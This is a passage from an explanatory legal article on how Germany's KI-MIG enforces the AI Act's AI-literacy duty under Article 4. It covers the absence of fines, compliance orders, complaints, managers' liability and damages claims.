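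Article 4 is not on this list either. Sections 16 and 17 only set the procedure for the EU's three tiers of fines and name the authorities that may impose those fines and the ones in section 15. Germany's general act on administrative offences allows a fine only if a law provided for it before the offence. So since the KI-MIG took effect, it has given no German authority a basis for fining an employer merely because its staff lack training. The AI Office's separate power over a small group of companies does not depend on German law.

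The German government sent its draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to parliament on 9 March. In it, the government acknowledged that Article 99(1) requires penalties beyond the three EU tiers, and described section 15 as listing every remaining duty whose breach can carry a fine. Article 4 is not on that list, so the government either thought that a breach of it could not carry a fine or overlooked it.

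The draft does not discuss Article 4 at this point, but there is a plausible legal reason for leaving it out. The German constitution requires laws that impose penalties, including administrative fines, to describe the punishable conduct precisely enough for people to know in advance what to avoid. The entries in section 15 mostly describe specific failures, such as not sending a document or not carrying out an assessment. Article 4 is much vaguer about what a company must do, both in the wording that applied in March 2026 and in the present wording.

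Parliament could have added the duty but did not. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's report of 10 June, proposed changes to many parts of the draft, including supervision and complaints, but none to the fines. The final act has the same four articles and €50,000 maximum as the draft.

Section 15 also refers to the AI Act "in the version of 13 June 2024", although the EU's amended version took effect two days before the KI-MIG. Even if section 15 had listed Article 4, the fine would have covered breaches of wording that no longer applied. To penalise breaches of the current duty, the German parliament would have to amend the KI-MIG or pass another law.

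Each member state, including France, sets its own penalties under Article 99(1), so a company with offices in several member states has to check the law in each. A vendor that cites a national fine for breaching the AI literacy duty should be able to name the provision that imposes it.

### Orders to train staff

German authorities may be able to order an employer to address a lack of staff training even if they cannot fine it. Section 11 of the KI-MIG gives the market surveillance authorities the powers in the AI Act and in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product supervision. The German government explained in its draft that the authorities can demand documents and information about compliance and require a company to end a breach. They can also inspect business premises without notice, normally only during business hours.

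Two provisions suggest that the product supervision rules cover an office with untrained staff, although the rules were written with goods such as toys and machines in mind. Article 74 of the AI Act extends the rules to all operators under the Act, including deployers, and Regulation 2019/1020 defines non-compliance as a failure to meet "any requirement" of the laws it covers. On that reading, an authority could order a deployer to brief the staff who use a chatbot. An order to stop using the chatbot would be harder to justify if the only fault was the lack of guidance.

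If a company ignores an order, the authority can threaten and then impose a penalty payment (Zwangsgeld). The KI-MIG has no special rule on this for the Bundesnetzagentur, the main market surveillance authority, so Germany's general law on administrative enforcement applies. That law caps a single payment at €25,000, but the authority can repeat it until the company complies. Because the payment is meant to enforce the order rather than punish the original breach, an employer that briefs its staff by the order's deadline pays nothing, even if it had long failed to do so.

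BaFin, the financial regulator, oversees banks' and insurers' AI systems that are directly connected with regulated business such as lending. It can impose penalty payments of up to €2.5 million under the act that governs it. An objection or lawsuit does not suspend a BaFin order under the KI-MIG or the penalty payment that backs it. An objection to a Bundesnetzagentur order, however, normally does suspend it, unless the regulator declares the order immediately enforceable. A bank whose staff lacked training on its credit-scoring system could therefore face a demand for millions, but only if it defied a BaFin order to train them.

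Section 17 of the KI-MIG rules out fines against public bodies, even for breaches that the EU fine tiers cover. Before acting against a public body, the market surveillance authority must normally inform the office that oversees it and let that office comment.

### How likely an inspection is

Routine checks on AI literacy seem unlikely. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced, when it took on its new role on 29 July, that it would monitor AI in sensitive areas such as managing workers, critical infrastructure and education, along with the transparency rules and the prohibited practices. It mentioned AI literacy only as something its AI Service Desk helps companies build. The announcement was a press release, not an enforcement plan, so it does not rule out action on Article 4.

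The regulator also has few people for the task. In its draft, the German government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 posts for its specialist work under the act, plus 9.8 for support. Those employees also advise companies, coordinate other authorities and run a test environment for new AI systems. They could visit only a tiny share of the German offices that use a chatbot. But an inspector already investigating something else, such as an undisclosed deepfake, might well ask how the company trained the person who made it.

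Official figures on how authorities use these powers will take time to appear. Article 99(11) requires member states to report their fines under the Act to the Commission every year, but a count of fines would not include cases where an authority told a company to brief its staff and the company did so. The German government must also complete a first review of the supervisory structure within 18 months of the KI-MIG taking effect, which means by late January 2028.

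### Complaints and whistleblowers

An inspection could also start with a complaint. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they haven't been harmed themselves. For example, an employee, a competitor or a training company could complain that a business hadn't explained its new software to staff.

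In Germany, people can submit complaints to the Bundesnetzagentur even if another authority is responsible. Under section 8 of the KI-MIG, the regulator passes the complaint on if necessary and tells the complainant who will handle it. The Bundesregierung explained that this applies whichever provision of the AI Act the complaint concerns, so it includes Article 4. The parliamentary committee added that the complaints system must allow people to submit "sufficiently precise and adequately reasoned" complaints. A complaint that names the tool, the department and the missing guidance will be more useful to an official than a general suspicion.

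The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the KI-MIG does not entitle the complainant to a particular result. The authority could ask the company a few questions and take no further action. If the company answers untruthfully, it could face the EU fine for misleading an authority.

Employees who report a breach also have legal protection. The KI-MIG adds infringements of the AI Act to Germany's whistleblower law, whether or not they carry a fine. The whistleblower law therefore bans retaliation against an employee who follows its reporting rules to report that colleagues are using AI without any guidance. An employer that dismissed the employee for the report could owe compensation and a fine for the retaliation, although it could not have been fined under the KI-MIG for the missing guidance.

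### Managers' liability

Section 130 of the German act on administrative offences lets an authority fine the owner of a business for failing to supervise it properly. Through another section of the same act, this extends to managing directors. There are three conditions:

- the owner or director intentionally or negligently failed to take the necessary supervisory measures;
- someone then breached a duty of the business, and the law punishes that breach with a fine or a criminal penalty;
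- proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder.

German law sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so a breach alone does not meet the second condition and cannot bring a fine under Section 130. Missing training can matter for the first and third conditions once an employee has done something else that is punishable. For example, if the marketing employee publishes an undisclosed deepfake and a short briefing would have prevented it, the managing director who never arranged one could be held liable for the lack of supervision, in addition to the company's own liability under the EU tiers.

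Managers' liability is still uncertain for breaches that carry fines under the AI Act itself. Section 16 of the KI-MIG applies the act on administrative offences to those breaches, but excludes that act's rules on the amount of fines and on when a company is liable. It does not exclude section 130 of that act, so its wording leaves managers exposed to fines. A defence lawyer could still argue that the AI Act's fines are meant for providers, deployers and other operators, and that a director is none of these.

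German company law also makes directors owe their company a duty to ensure that it obeys the law, whether or not a particular rule carries a fine. If a lack of training causes the company a loss, the company can try to recover it from the director who ignored Article 4. It would have to show that the omission caused the loss, which is easier if there has been an expensive mistake with a chatbot.

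### Whether Article 4 is only an appeal

Some lawyers have doubted that Article 4 is a real obligation. Before the original version applied, the law firm CMS described it as "formulated as an appeal rather than as a concrete obligation", and thought the absence of fines reflected this. In the same article, CMS warned companies not to neglect their "training obligation". It also thought a company could breach its general duty of care if proper training would have prevented damage.

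The opposite view, that Article 4 is binding, has more support. Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz*, an article by four lawyers in the journal Betriebs-Berater, treat Article 4 as a directly applicable duty that covers all uses of AI. Bünnings (2025), in *KI-Kompetenz*, a set of slides for a Bundesnetzagentur event, likewise told companies that they "must" ensure sufficient literacy. Both texts deal with the original wording, but the amended duty is binding too. A duty can be binding without a fine, since authorities can enforce it by ordering someone to comply. CMS has a point that the duty is vague, which would make an order harder to defend in court except in clear cases.

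The scope of the duty is also open to argument. Ruttloff and colleagues see good reasons to apply it only to staff who use AI systems or might do so, which would exclude a cleaner who never uses one. But they think authorities or courts might extend Article 4 to companies that only make general-purpose AI models, although the text mentions only AI systems. They point out that the Act's definition of a provider includes such companies and that a system's users need to understand the model behind it. That extension would be a stretch, because the Act distinguishes between models and systems in many other places, and a court would have even less room to read Article 4 that broadly if money depended on it.

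### Claims for damages

If someone harmed by an employee's misuse of AI seeks compensation in a German court, the court would have to decide whether Article 4 itself supports the claim. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who culpably breaches a law intended to protect others must compensate them for the resulting harm. The law's purpose must include protecting individuals like the claimant against this kind of harm, not just benefiting the public in general.

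A rejected job applicant who claims harm from a breach of Article 4 could rely on two points. Ruttloff and colleagues take the article's purpose to include protecting fundamental rights, health and safety, and companies must consider the people on whom they will use a system. But Article 4 gives the applicant no right to demand anything from the company, and it leaves the choice of measures to the employer. The 2026 wording makes a claim harder still, because an employer need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. It would therefore not be enough to show that one recruiter knew too little. The applicant would have to show that the employer's measures were inadequate and that suitable ones would have prevented the harm.

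Claimants have easier routes that don't depend on this question. Ruttloff and colleagues warn that poor training can contribute to other breaches and make it much harder for a company to clear itself of blame. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, for example, if an employee unlawfully harms an outsider while doing their job, the law presumes that the employer was at fault. The employer can rebut the presumption by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with due care, or that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose an employee publishes a chatbot's invented claim that a local builder has been convicted of fraud, and the builder loses customers. A dated record of warning staff about made-up facts would help the employer prove that it took care, which would be difficult if it had given no guidance.

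The training record matters less in claims by customers who have a contract. If a tax adviser's employee copies a false deadline from a chatbot and the client misses the real one, German contract law treats the employee's negligence as the adviser's own. The adviser generally has to pay compensation even if the employee was well trained. The amount depends on the client's loss, not on the adviser's turnover.
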